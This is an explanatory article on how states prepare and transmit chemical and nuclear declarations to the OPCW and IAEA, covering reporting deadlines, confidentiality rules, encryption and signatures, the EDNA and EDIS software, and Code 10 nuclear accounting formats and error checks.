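# Electronic declaration systems and secure data channels between states, the OPCW and the IAEA

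## What states declare, to whom and how often

In arms control, a declaration is a formal statement by a state to an international organisation about materials, facilities or activities that a treaty covers. Two organisations routinely receive declarations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and provides for monitoring of the civilian production of certain chemicals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, applies nuclear safeguards, which are accounting checks and inspections meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144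 also had an Additional Protocol, which requires them to report additional information on sites, research, manufacturing and trade.

States now submit much of this information electronically. The OPCW's Secure Information Exchange System (SIX) carries encrypted files, and the IAEA's State Declarations Portal (SDP) takes submissions over the web. Proposals for states to report on large AI computing clusters would require a similar but much faster channel. The usefulness of any such channel depends first on what states report and how old the information is when it arrives.

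### The chain from plant to secretariat

A chemical plant records what it makes and sells, a reactor or fuel factory keeps a ledger of its nuclear material, and each reports to an office of its own government. Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, every member state must designate or establish a National Authority as the focal point for dealings with the OPCW and other members. The authority collects the chemical companies' figures, works out national totals and files the declaration with the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff. For nuclear safeguards, the equivalent office is the state or regional authority (SRA). The IAEA's template for the detailed arrangements with each state has blanks for this authority's name and for the route by which letters reach it: directly, through the state's mission in Vienna, or some other way.

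States rely on domestic law to collect information from chemical companies and nuclear operators. In the United States, a 1998 act lets the government require chemical companies to submit declarations and admit inspectors, according to the US rule *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules have corresponding sections for nuclear operators on accounting records and inventory change reports.

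Companies report to their own governments rather than directly to the OPCW or the IAEA, mainly because treaties bind the states that join them, and the power to compel a company belongs to its own government. The OPCW's treaty therefore obliges each state to pass criminal law against prohibited activities and to make sure that anyone on its territory uses toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. In the nuclear case, the state also does part of the checking. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153, is the agency's model for negotiating safeguards agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states. It requires each state to run its own system of accounting and control. The IAEA then verifies that system's findings, partly with its own measurements, and avoids duplicating the state's work.

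States report on themselves, so a government that wanted to hide something would control the declaration as well as the plant. Both treaties add inspections for that reason.

### The reporting calendar

The information a state must declare to the OPCW depends on the chemical. The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 lists warfare agents such as sarin and their closest precursors, Schedule 2 lists chemicals with some civilian use, and Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The detail required decreases from one schedule to the next (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000, *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention*). A state must declare a Schedule 2 plant site above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical, and must give actual quantities. It must declare a Schedule 3 site above 30 tonnes a year, but may give a range, such as "200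 to 1,000 tonnes". States also declare plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals, and give their production as a range.

Nuclear accounting is finer. The IAEA model divides a state's nuclear activities into material balance areas, zones for which the operator can account for everything that enters, leaves or stays. Three kinds of record describe each zone. An inventory change report lists movements batch by batch, a physical inventory listing records what a count actually found, and a material balance report compares the two:

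material unaccounted for = opening inventory + increases − decreases − closing physical inventory

If a zone starts with 100 kg, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, the books show 90 kg. A count of 89.8 kg leaves 0.2 kg unaccounted for, and inspectors must judge whether measurement error explains it.

In the table below, the OPCW deadlines come from the Convention and its Verification Annex, and the nuclear accounting deadlines come from INFCIRC/153. The Additional Protocol dates follow the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), and a US Department of Energy fact sheet (2021) gives the same dates.

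| Report | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **To the OPCW** | | |
| Initial declaration | Relevant chemicals and facilities | 30 days after the Convention enters into force for the state |
| Annual declaration on past activities (ADPA) | The previous calendar year | 90 days after the end of that year |
| Annual declaration on anticipated activities, Schedule 1 | The coming calendar year | At least 90 days before the year begins |
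| Annual declaration on anticipated activities, Schedules 2 and 3 | The coming calendar year | At least 60 days before the year begins; for later additions, at least 5 days before the activity |
| **To the IAEA, under a safeguards agreement** | | |
| Initial report | All nuclear material under safeguards | 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force |
| Inventory change report | Receipts, shipments and other changes | 30 days after the end of the month in which the changes "occurred or were established" |
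| Material balance report | Books against physical count | 30 days after the physical inventory |
| Physical inventory listing | Every batch present at the count | Attached to the material balance report |
| Special report | Possible loss of material, or an unexpected change in containment | Without delay |
| **To the IAEA, under an Additional Protocol** | | |
| Initial declaration | Sites, research, manufacturing and other activities | 180 days after entry into force |
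| Annual update | The previous calendar year | 15 May |
| Quarterly export declaration | Exports of listed equipment and non-nuclear material | 60 days after the end of the quarter |

The reporting schedule varies by state. States with very little nuclear material can have a small quantities protocol, which suspends some routine requirements. The original version of that protocol, which 13 states still had in mid-2025, suspends even the duty to send an initial report, and the IAEA no longer draws a safeguards conclusion for those states. States that possess chemical weapons have additional deadlines for destruction plans and progress reports.

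The deadlines allow long gaps between an event and its report. Suppose a plant makes a declarable batch of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, on 1 January 2025. The declaration on past activities is due 90 days after the year ends, on 31 March 2026, so the batch may go unreported for 454 days, or nearly fifteen months. This is the longest lag the deadline allows, though a leap year adds a day. A batch made on 31 December 2025 must be declared within 90 days. The Secretariat should already have the site's planned activities for 2025, because the declaration on anticipated activities was due some two months before the year began.

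A state must dispatch a monthly inventory change report within 60 days of the change at most, if the change is established when it happens. For a shipment on 1 March, the month ends 30 days later and the state then has another 30 days, until 30 April, to dispatch the report. The words "or were established" allow a longer delay when a change is discovered late. If an operator discovers in June that an April measurement was wrong, the correction counts as a June change, and the clause does not limit how long such a discovery can take.

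The longest delay in the table is for the Additional Protocol's annual update, which can report an activity 499 days after it took place. An export can go unreported for 151 days. Because annual updates are all due on the same date, the IAEA guidelines invite states to file early, to spare the agency a "sudden flood of data on 15 May".

Except for the special report, none of these filings would reveal a violation in progress. Declarations give inspectors a baseline to test. In its guide to the provision of information, the IAEA calls them the basis for its verification activities and says their quality and timeliness strongly affect how efficiently it can work. Tanzman and Kellman explain why punctuality matters even when a report is a year old. Each state must break down its trade in Schedule 3 chemicals by partner country, so the OPCW can easily follow up an ambiguous entry if every state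 files completely and on time. If many states file late or carelessly, evidence of a real violation is hard to pick out from the technical faults. A careless declaration can also hurt the state that filed it, since inspectors who notice an inconsistency may ask to see other parts of the plant.

### Who may read a declaration

Information about a plant's capacity, output and customers is commercially valuable, and the layout of a nuclear site can be security-sensitive. Both treaties start by limiting what the organisation may ask for to the minimum it needs.

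The OPCW treats information as confidential if the state that supplied it designates it so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could cause damage. Guidelines for declaring states, reproduced in OPCW (2008), sort this information into three levels of rising sensitivity: OPCW Restricted, OPCW Protected and OPCW Highly Protected. The level depends on how much disclosure could harm a state, a company, a person or the OPCW itself, and on how much advantage it could give someone else. The member states agreed a revised text of the classification system in OPCW (2017).

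Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, OPCW staff may see confidential material only if their work requires it. They must sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW must also notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state.

The Confidentiality Annex gives member states, and not only the Secretariat, routine access to one another's confidential declarations because they need assurance that the others comply. The Verification Annex limits what they can see. For Schedule 2 plant sites, a member can request a list that gives each site's name, owner, address and main activities and identifies the chemicals, but omits production capacity and the quantities made.

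Under the IAEA model agreement, the agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may not pass what it learns to any other state, organisation or person, except its Board of Governors and staff who need the information for their safeguards duties, and they receive only what the work requires. Publishing a summary takes a Board decision and the consent of the states concerned. The model agreement also lets a state keep documents with especially sensitive design information at home, where the IAEA can examine them.

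### Encryption, signatures and fingerprints

Everything else has to be sent, and public-key encryption protects it in transit with a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. RSA, a widely used method, does this with powers and remainders, which can be shown with very small numbers.

Say a national authority wants to report 4 tonnes. The Secretariat has published the public key (3, 33). The authority raises 4 to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. It sends 31. The Secretariat's private key is the exponent 7. It raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33, and the remainder is 4. Someone who intercepts the 31 and knows the public key still lacks the 7. With numbers this small he could find it by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody has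 a practical way to split. (For long files, software encrypts the contents with a faster one-off key and uses the public key only to lock that one.)

Encryption does not show who sent the file, because anyone can use the Secretariat's public key. An intruder could replace the 31 with a 3, and the Secretariat would decrypt it to 9 tonnes without noticing the change. To make such changes detectable, the authority adds a digital signature made with its own private key, which the Secretariat checks with the authority's public key. The authority's public key is (3, 55) and its private exponent is 27. It raises 4 to the power 27, divides by 55 and takes the remainder, 49, as the signature. The Secretariat raises 49 to the power 3, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 4. If the file now contains 9, the Secretariat knows that somebody has changed it. Only the holder of the private exponent could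 have produced a matching signature. In practice the authority encrypts the signature along with the file, because anybody with its public key could otherwise recover the 4 from the 49.

A declaration is too long to sign as a single number, so software computes a hash of the file and signs that instead. The hash is a short value of fixed length that changes if any character in the file changes.

The Secretariat must still be sure that (3, 55) is the authority's key and not an impostor's. Officials can check this by telephone using the key's fingerprint, a short hash of the public key. If the hash simply added the digits, the fingerprint would be 3 + 5 + 5 = 13. An official in the capital would read out "13", and a colleague in The Hague would check that the key on file gives the same number. An impostor's key (3, 51) would give 9. Adding digits would be useless in practice because countless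 other keys also give 13. A real hash function such as SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result.

### An authentic report can be false

Encryption provides confidentiality, which means that only the intended reader can read the file. A signature provides integrity, which means that the file has not changed since its author signed it, and authenticity, which means that it comes from the holder of a particular key. Both assurances depend on the private key staying in the right hands, because anyone who steals it can produce equally valid signatures.

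No calculation on the file can show whether the declaration is true. Suppose a plant made 40 tonnes and its manager reported 4. The national authority signs and encrypts the 4, the Secretariat decrypts it, and every check passes. The result is the same if the manager reported 40 and an official in the capital changed it to 4 before signing. The authority's signature covers only the transmission from the capital to the Secretariat, so it does not show what the plant told the authority.

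Evidence that a declaration is true has to come from outside it. OPCW inspectors compare declared Schedule 2 production with plant records and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. IAEA inspectors can check reports against the operator's ledgers, measure the nuclear material themselves and test the calibration of the operator's instruments. A signature helps inspectors because a state that has signed a figure cannot easily claim later to have sent a different one.

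## How a chemical declaration is prepared: forms, codes and the EDNA and EDIS software

Before a national authority can sign or encrypt a chemical declaration, it must gather the figures from companies and put them into a format that the OPCW's computers can read. The OPCW's Declarations Handbook contains the forms and guidance for filling them in. An authority can complete the forms with the OPCW's EDNA (Electronic Declarations Tool for National Authorities), its successor EDIS (Electronic Declaration Information System), or its own software.

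A hypothetical plant made 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes and a precursor of mustard gas, in 2025. The plant blended 25 tonnes into ink on site, sold 10 tonnes to domestic customers and exported 5 tonnes to the Netherlands. The declaration threshold for this chemical is 1 tonne a year, so the state must declare the site.

### From the company to its government

Each state decides how its companies report. British companies use a government website, which the UK National Authority's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) explains to site managers. A manager who logs in finds a declaration for each site. If the company has filed before, the declaration already includes the details of the site and its plants and last year's list of suppliers and customers. The manager adds the year's chemicals and quantities. Colleagues can see the draft, but the authority cannot until the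 company submits it.

The website then checks that every mandatory field has an entry and that the quantities add up. If the manager of the thiodiglycol plant typed 4 tonnes of production instead of 40, the 25, 10 and 5 tonnes used, sold and exported would no longer match the total, and a check of this kind would stop the form until someone corrected it. To submit the form, the manager selects a job title and ticks a box to agree to a statement. Users log in with a username and password, and the procedure includes no digital signature. Officials review each submission and can send it back for amendment.

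### The record and its codes

The plant's record for the OPCW might look like this. The entries are illustrative, and the real forms have more fields.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Declaration | Past activities, 2025 |
| Plant site code | EX-017 |
| Site | Name, owner and address |
| Chemical | Thiodiglycol, CAS number 111-48-8, Schedule 2 |
| Production | 40 tonnes |
| Processing | 25 tonnes |
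| Consumption | None |
| Export | 5 tonnes, to the Netherlands |
| Purpose | Ink-making on site, sale at home, direct export |
| Confidentiality | OPCW Protected |

The Convention defines production, processing and consumption more narrowly than everyday speech does. Production means forming a chemical through a reaction. Processing means a physical step, such as blending or purifying, that doesn't turn the chemical into a different one, and consumption means converting it into another chemical. Blending thiodiglycol into ink is therefore processing, although a manager might well think of the 25 tonnes as consumed. A UK government report on the Convention explains that states declare only production, imports and exports for Schedule 3 chemicals, so the distinction between processing and consumption doesn't affect those declarations.

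Names are a poor way to identify a chemical. Thiodiglycol is also 2,2'-thiodiethanol and bis(2-hydroxyethyl) sulfide, and a program comparing two declarations could take these for three substances. The Chemical Abstracts Service, a registry of chemicals, gives each substance one number, whatever people call it. The final digit of a CAS number is a check on the others. For 111-48-8, multiply each of the other digits by its position, counting from the right, and add the results:

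8 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 28

The sum ends in 8, which matches the final digit. If someone swaps the 4 and the 8, the sum is 32. A program can then reject the number because it ends in 8 instead of 2.

Some entries in the schedules cover whole families of chemicals, and not every member of a family has a CAS number. The OPCW uses its own key to identify those that don't. Its Handbook on Chemicals lists the chemicals the treaty covers, and EDNA comes with a database drawn from the handbook, so an official can pick thiodiglycol, for example, from a list instead of typing its CAS number.

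The plant site code similarly identifies a place, so a reader can connect this year's record with last year's even if the site has changed its name or owner.

Where a state may give a range instead of an exact quantity, the ranges are standard too. The Convention has five for Schedule 3 production: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000. A code for each range lets software compare plants and years without interpreting phrases such as "roughly 900 tonnes". However, the codes don't show changes within a range, so a plant that grows from 250 to 950 tonnes a year still reports the same code.

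### Preparing the national file in EDNA

The thiodiglycol figures now go into the national declaration with those from every other site in the country. The OPCW's *EDNA User Guide*, written for version 2.5 of the program, describes this work in detail. EDNA runs on a Windows computer and normally keeps its database on the same machine. An authority can put the database on a network server instead, but the OPCW preferred the single machine, where EDNA could make its own backups and the authority did not need its IT department.

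An official opens a new declaration for 2025 and picks the plant from the authority's stored list of sites. EDNA shows what the site declared in earlier years, and one button copies an old record into the new declaration, replacing anything already there. The official must then update the copied figures. According to a 2012 OPCW flyer, an authority with no electronic records could request a CD from the OPCW containing one of the authority's own recent declarations and load that.

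This saves a lot of typing, because a state may have hundreds of plants making unscheduled organic chemicals whose names and addresses stay the same from one year to the next. Such plants made up 4,617, or 84 percent, of the 5,502 declarable facilities that OPCW (2025) counted at the end of 2024.

National totals go on separate forms, one for each chemical, with a further form that breaks down imports and exports by country. An official can enter the totals by hand or let EDNA add them up from the individual sites. In automatic mode, the official can also enter traders, who have no plant to declare but whose shipments count toward the totals. If a trader exported 0.4 tonnes of thiodiglycol to Belgium, EDNA would add that to the plant's 5 tonnes and report national exports of 5.4 tonnes. In the breakdown by country, the authority may give the exact amount for Belgium or state only that it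 is below the 1-tonne threshold. The trader's entry stays in the authority's database, because the file for the OPCW contains only the totals.

The official also sets a default confidentiality level for the whole declaration. A setting on one form overrides the default, and a setting on one field overrides both. For instance, the official could mark the declaration OPCW Restricted and raise only the plant's production figure to OPCW Protected.

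When the declaration is ready, EDNA lists any outstanding warnings. The official must tick boxes to confirm the classification and that the warnings need no further action. The official must also tick a box promising that nobody will alter the files before delivery, which was the safeguard against tampering at this stage. EDNA then stamps the declaration with the date and time and writes the files to a folder or a CD. At the time of the flyer, the authority sent the CD to The Hague with a cover letter, through the state's permanent representative to the OPCW. Since 2014 states have also been able to send files online through SIX.

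The time stamp matters if the figures change later. Suppose the company finds that it made 42 tonnes, not 40. The official corrects the record, and EDNA marks that form as updated. Version 2.5 produces the whole declaration again. Earlier versions could send the changes alone, but the OPCW removed that option because it sometimes caused submission errors. EDNA also lets an official remove the time stamp from a declaration submitted by mistake. If the official does this after the file has gone to the OPCW, the date that separates the original from its amendments changes, and the state's database and the OPCW's can end up with different versions.

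### XML, CTFS and files from other software

EDNA writes the declaration as XML, a text format that puts a label around each value. In XML the thiodiglycol record might look something like this, with labels invented for the purpose:

```
<plantSite code="EX-017">
  <chemical cas="111-48-8" schedule="2">
    <production unit="tonne">40</production>
    <processing unit="tonne">25</processing>
    <export unit="tonne" country="NL">5</export>
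  </chemical>
</plantSite>
```

A person can read this, and a program can load it and identify each number. EDNA can also produce the same forms as web pages for officials to review.

States could also use a second format, CTFS. EDNA reads both formats and can convert between them, so an authority whose own system produced CTFS files did not have to rebuild that system. EDNA can also check whether files from other software follow the required format. But by 2021, the OPCW counted a declaration as electronic only if it included XML files.

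EDNA can import a file into an open declaration if both are of the same type and year, which is useful when two offices have each prepared a part. If both parts contain a record for the same site, the official chooses which to keep. EDNA does not check the national totals for duplicates, so if both files have a form for thiodiglycol, the chemical appears twice until someone notices and removes one.

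### What the checks catch

EDNA distinguishes between errors and warnings. An error is an entry that cannot be right, such as text in a number field, and the program will not save it. A warning marks something that looks inconsistent, but the official can still submit the declaration. The rules for both come from those the OPCW applies to declarations it receives, so an authority can fix many problems before submitting the declaration.

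The table applies these checks to the thiodiglycol plant.

| Mistake | What EDNA does |
|---|---|
| The official types "forty" or −40 for production | Refuses to save the entry |
| The official gives a second Schedule 2 site the code EX-017 | Rejects the code |
| National exports are 5 tonnes, but the amounts typed in by country add up to 4 | Shows a warning |
| Two merged files both contain national totals for thiodiglycol | Nothing |
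| The official copies last year's 38 tonnes and forgets to update it | Nothing, since 38 is a plausible figure |
| The manager reports the 25 tonnes of ink-making as consumption | Nothing, if the rest of the record agrees |
| The company leaves 10 tonnes out of both production and sales | Nothing, since the remaining figures still add up |

Errors in units are also easy to miss. The OPCW guide repeatedly reminds users to set the correct unit of weight. If someone enters every quantity in the wrong unit, the totals still agree. EDNA displays last year's figures beside the new ones, so a person who compares them might notice the mistake. The guide acknowledges that a declaration without warnings may still be wrong, and that a warning may concern correct figures.

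Copying old records prevents typing errors in an address that has not changed, but it makes some of these mistakes more likely because an outdated production figure looks the same as a current one. A figure identical to last year's is therefore weak evidence that the plant's output stayed the same.

In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections, and after 108 of them it recommended that the state provide further information in its declarations. Because of errors in declarations, inspectors made three more trips to plants that turned out not to be subject to inspection. EDNA uses the figures entered to determine whether a plant making unscheduled chemicals is subject to inspection, so a wrong figure can produce a wrong answer without warning. The OPCW does not say what the three errors were or which software the states had used.

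### EDIS and the slow move away from EDNA

The OPCW released EDIS in February 2020. According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Verification Information System* (2021), the first version had all of EDNA's features and also allowed several people to work on a declaration from different places, states to declare riot control agents (mainly tear gases), and authorities to manage their SIX users. A second version, in September 2021, added declarations and reports on old chemical weapons.

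The change that most affects the thiodiglycol plant is that companies can use EDIS too. EDNA was a program for the national authority, and an official might have to retype figures that a company had sent on paper. EDIS is a web application in which the plant's manager can enter the 40 tonnes and send the record to the authority electronically, which removes one chance to mistype the figure.

The software's built-in list of chemicals also needs updating. When states added new chemicals to Schedule 1, including Novichok nerve agents, the OPCW had to issue a new version of EDIS in September 2020 so that authorities could declare them.

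The table below shows how many states filed their annual declarations on past activities electronically, and which software they used. The figures come from the 2021 status report and two others in the same series, the OPCW's *Status Report on the Verification Information System* (2020 and 2022). For 2019 and 2020, the last column is the total minus EDNA and EDIS users.

| Year of filing | States filing electronically | EDNA | EDIS | Other software |
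|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 53 | 48 | Not yet released | 5 |
| 2020 | 48 | 38 | 5 | 5 |
| 2021 | 54 | 29 | 20 | 5 |
| 2022 | 53 | 24 | 24 | 5 |

EDIS gained 15 users between 2020 and 2021 while EDNA lost only nine, so some of the new EDIS users had probably not filed electronically the year before. After that, the shift from EDNA to EDIS slowed. Two years after EDIS was released, as many states still used EDNA as used EDIS, even though the OPCW had stopped teaching EDNA in 2019.

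The status reports give no reason for this, but some causes are fairly easy to guess. EDIS came out just before the pandemic, and the OPCW taught it only by video until 2022. EDNA was already enough for a state that wanted only to file its annual industry declaration, and the OPCW still accepted EDNA files. An authority that had used EDNA for years also had its list of sites, notes and earlier declarations there. Officials who open a program once or twice a year have little reason to learn another. The OPCW released no new version of EDIS in 2024, partly because it had other priorities and partly because too few states wanted new features.

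Public figures for later years mostly cover how states sent their declarations rather than which software they used to prepare them. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) states that 83 states had declared activities for 2024 by 31 May 2025, and that 43 states had used SIX. The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026) reports that 72 declarations for 2025 had arrived by 21 April 2026, 42 of them through SIX. SIX can carry any document, so these figures don't measure how many states have moved to EDIS. A September 2025 status report on the OPCW's verification software may contain newer counts. The OPCW's *Report of the 110th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) lists it among the papers noted.

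Many states had not adopted either program. Of the 81 declarations the OPCW had to process in 2021, 27 contained no XML files, according to its *Electronic Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities* (2021). But 95 percent of all declared sites were in electronic form, so those 27 states had at most 5 percent of the sites. If the total was close to the 5,502 facilities of 2024, they had at most about ten sites each on average. An authority with ten sites can fill in the forms by hand and would save little by installing software.

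Some states that filed electronically also sent a paper copy and called the paper the "authoritative" version. The Secretariat then had to check the electronic data against the paper, which took up some of the time that electronic filing was meant to save.

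## How nuclear declarations are prepared: Code 10 records and Protocol Reporter

States send the IAEA two kinds of nuclear declaration. Accounting reports consist almost entirely of codes and weights, which a computer can process. Additional Protocol declarations describe buildings, research projects and factories, largely in sentences, so an analyst has to read them. States have less freedom over the format of accounting reports, which they agree on with the IAEA in advance. For Additional Protocol declarations, the IAEA provides guidelines and a free program called Protocol Reporter, but states don't have to use either.

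### Code 10 and its formats

When a state concludes a safeguards agreement, it also negotiates subsidiary arrangements with the IAEA, which set out how the agreement will work in practice. Code 10 of these arrangements fixes the content and format of accounting reports. Each plant has a facility attachment, which lists its material balance areas and the codes its reports may use.

*Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification* (Cain, Kovacic and colleagues, 2018) explains the rules for nuclear declarations to programmers who build reporting systems. It comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee that also helped design the current version of Protocol Reporter. Code 10 has a fixed format and a labelled format, and each state must use the one specified in its subsidiary arrangements.

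The fixed format dates from the early 1970s, when computers read data from cards with 80 columns. Every entry is a line of 80 characters, and the meaning of each character depends on its position. The weight, for example, occupies columns 38 to 45. A state can submit fixed-format reports on paper or electronically. Cain and colleagues consider the format practical for states with small or moderate nuclear programmes.

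A Code 10 record has only 80 columns, and a weight can take up at most eight characters, including any decimal point. If an area starts the year with 101,375,460.7 grams of enriched uranium (about 101 tonnes), the state has to split the number over three lines: 99,999,999 grams, 1,375,461 grams and 0.7 grams. The entry number has only two columns, so a report can hold at most 99 entries. Cain and colleagues advise states to stop at 90 in case they need to add some later.

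The labelled format followed in the late 1970s, because larger countries joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed more room. Its model text is the IAEA's *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017). A three-digit label precedes each value and a number sign (#) follows it, so values can vary in length. For example, label 630 marks the weight of enriched uranium. The state and the IAEA can agree on extra fields. Labelled reports must be electronic.

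In 2018, according to Cain and colleagues, the IAEA was also working on an XML format but had not finished it. In April 2025 the IAEA's *Other Documents* page still listed the labelled model of 2017 and no XML version, which suggests that XML had not replaced the older formats by then. Some national systems already use XML. For example, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, gives operators instructions for formatting their inventory and material balance data as XML. The labelled format already names every value, as XML does, so switching to XML would add little information. The main advantage would be that programmers could read and check the files with ordinary XML software.

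### One inventory change, field by field

Cain and colleagues illustrate the fixed format with a fictitious state, Neptune, which exports a fuel assembly in September 2014. A header line identifies the report, and each inventory change has its own line. The table below shows the main fields for the export. The meanings of the material description codes come from the IAEA model.

| Columns | Field | Entry | Meaning |
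|---|---|---|---|
| Header | Facility | NND- | The plant |
| Header | Material balance area | NND3 | The part of the plant that is reporting |
| Header | Report number | 181 | The area's 181st report |
| 1–2 | Entry number | 16 | The sixteenth entry in the report |
| 4–9 | Date of change | 140918 | 18 September 2014 |
| 10–13 | From | NND3 | The shipper |
| 14–17 | To | VV | The receiving country |
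| 18–19 | Type of change | SF | "Shipment foreign", an export |
| 20 | Key measurement point | 5 | The point in the plant where the operator accounts for this flow |
| 21–28 | Batch | FUEL0114 | The name of the batch |
| 29–32 | Number of items | 1 | One fuel assembly |
| 33–36 | Material description | BV2F | Complete fuel element (B), oxide containing a neutron absorber (V), in a shipping or storage container (2), fresh (F) |
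| 37 | Element | E | Enriched uranium |
| 38–47 | Weight and unit | 180051 G | 180,051 grams of uranium |
| 48–56 | Fissile weight and isotope | 5420 G | 5,420 grams of uranium-235 |
| 72 | Measurement basis | N | Another area determined the weight, and NND3 is reporting it for the first time |
| 74–79 | Correction to | Blank | This is a new entry |
| 80 | Record type | 2 | An entry in an inventory change report |

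The two weights show that uranium-235 makes up about 3 percent of the uranium. Sent electronically, the entry is a single line:

```
16 140918NND3VV  SF5FUEL0114   1BV2FE  180051G     5420G               N       2
```

If a program inserts one extra space before the weight, columns 38 to 45 contain 18005 instead of 180051, and the recorded weight is about a tenth of the correct one. In this case a check would probably catch the mistake, because the next two columns would contain "1G", which is not a unit.

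In the labelled format, the core of the same record would look like this:

```
411:SF#412:20140918#430:B/V/2/F#446:FUEL0114#470:1#630:180051G#670:5420G#
```

In the format that uses separators between fields, an extra space does not change which digits belong to the weight, as it can in the fixed format. Batch names cannot contain the separators, which are the colon, slash, semicolon and number sign. Cain and colleagues suggest that states using the fixed format also avoid these characters if they might switch later. Both formats use Ø for the letter O because a person can easily read FUELO114 and FUEL0114 as the same batch, but a computer treats them as different.

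Each area has one unbroken sequence of report numbers for all report types. After report 180, the next must be 181, even if one is an inventory listing and the other an inventory change report. The area, report number and entry number together identify an entry, so the export above is entry 16 of report 181 for area NND3.

The type of change also covers events other than transport. When a reactor consumes uranium and produces plutonium, the operator reports the uranium consumed as nuclear loss (LN) and the plutonium produced as nuclear production (NP). Other codes cover measured waste, accidental losses and material found unexpectedly.

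The measurement basis shows where a weight came from. Cain and colleagues illustrate it by following a fuel assembly through three areas. The fuel factory determines how much uranium the assembly contains and reports the weight with an M. When the assembly arrives at the reactor, the reactor copies that weight and reports it with an N. In its next inventory listing, the reactor repeats the weight with an L because it has already reported it. When the fuel comes out of the core, the operator calculates how much uranium is left and how much plutonium has formed, and reports the results with an M, although nobody has weighed anything. The reactor repeats those results with a T for as long as the spent fuel stays in storage. A new area that receives the fuel starts again with N.

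An analyst can therefore tell whether ten reports of the same weight come from ten measurements or one. Under these rules, the Neptune export should probably have an L, because the assembly had to enter NND3 before leaving, and NND3 would normally have reported its weight on entry.

### When a typing error looks like missing uranium

According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), accountancy is the fundamental safeguards measure, and containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras, complement it. Accountancy depends on comparing the books with a physical count, and the difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF). Suppose an area handling natural uranium, which states report in kilograms, starts with 1,000 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg to other areas in the same country. A count at the end of the period finds 1,048 kg.

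MUF = beginning inventory + increases − decreases − ending inventory = 1,000 + 200 − 150 − 1,048 = 2 kg

In the material balance report, each term has its own code.

| Code | Entry | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| PB | Beginning physical inventory | 1,000 kg |
| RD | Domestic receipts | 200 kg |
| SD | Domestic shipments | 150 kg |
| BA | Adjusted ending book inventory | 1,050 kg |
| PE | Ending physical inventory | 1,048 kg |
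| MF | Material unaccounted for | 2 kg |

The word "adjusted" refers to differences between shipper and receiver. An area books a receipt at the weight the shipper gave. If it then weighs the 200 kg and finds 199 kg, it reports a shipper/receiver difference of 1 kg. The book inventory drops to 1,049 kg and MUF to 1 kg. The kilogram removed from MUF has still not been found, but the inspectors now know that the discrepancy arose before the material entered the process, and they can ask the shipper about its scales.

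Rounding also creates small differences between reports. States may round to the nearest kilogram or gram, although the IAEA recommends unrounded figures. For two receipts of 100.4 kg each, the inventory change report lists 100 kg twice, while the material balance report rounds the total of 200.8 kg to 201 kg. The state then adds a rounding adjustment of −1 kg so that the two reports agree.

A single wrong keystroke can cause larger differences. The table below shows five mistakes applied to the same area, where the count is still 1,048 kg.

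| Mistake | Book inventory | MUF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,050 kg | 2 kg |
| A clerk types the shipment as 105 kg instead of 150 kg | 1,095 kg | 47 kg |
| A clerk leaves out the shipment | 1,200 kg | 152 kg |
| A clerk enters the receipt twice | 1,250 kg | 202 kg |
| A clerk gives the shipment the code for a receipt | 1,350 kg | 302 kg |
| A clerk enters the shipment twice | 900 kg | −148 kg |

In the first four cases uranium seems to have disappeared, although nobody has touched it. In the last case the area seems to have gained 148 kg, and an apparent gain can hide a theft. If a clerk enters the shipment twice and somebody steals 150 kg, the count is 898 kg, the books show 900 kg and MUF is 2 kg again, so the theft does not show in the balance for this area. The IAEA can find the false shipment by comparing it with the receipts the other area reports.

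A wrong element code affects two accounts. States often keep separate balances for enriched, natural and depleted uranium. If the clerk records the 150 kg shipment as depleted uranium, the natural uranium account shows 152 kg missing and the depleted uranium account shows a gain of 150 kg. An inspector who compares the two balances can guess the cause.

Units can also cause errors, since states report natural uranium in kilograms and enriched uranium in grams. When a plant blends 10 kg of natural uranium into enriched uranium, it reports a category change with the code NE. The natural uranium account goes down by 10 kg, and the enriched uranium account goes up by 10,000 g. If somebody adds 10 to the enriched account instead, the next count will show 9,990 g more than the account.

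### How a state corrects an entry

To correct a mistake in a report it has already sent, a state puts a new entry in a later report and refers back to the old one, which it cannot overwrite. The new entry repeats every field, including those that were already correct. There is no time limit for corrections, but a state must report a change once it knows one is necessary.

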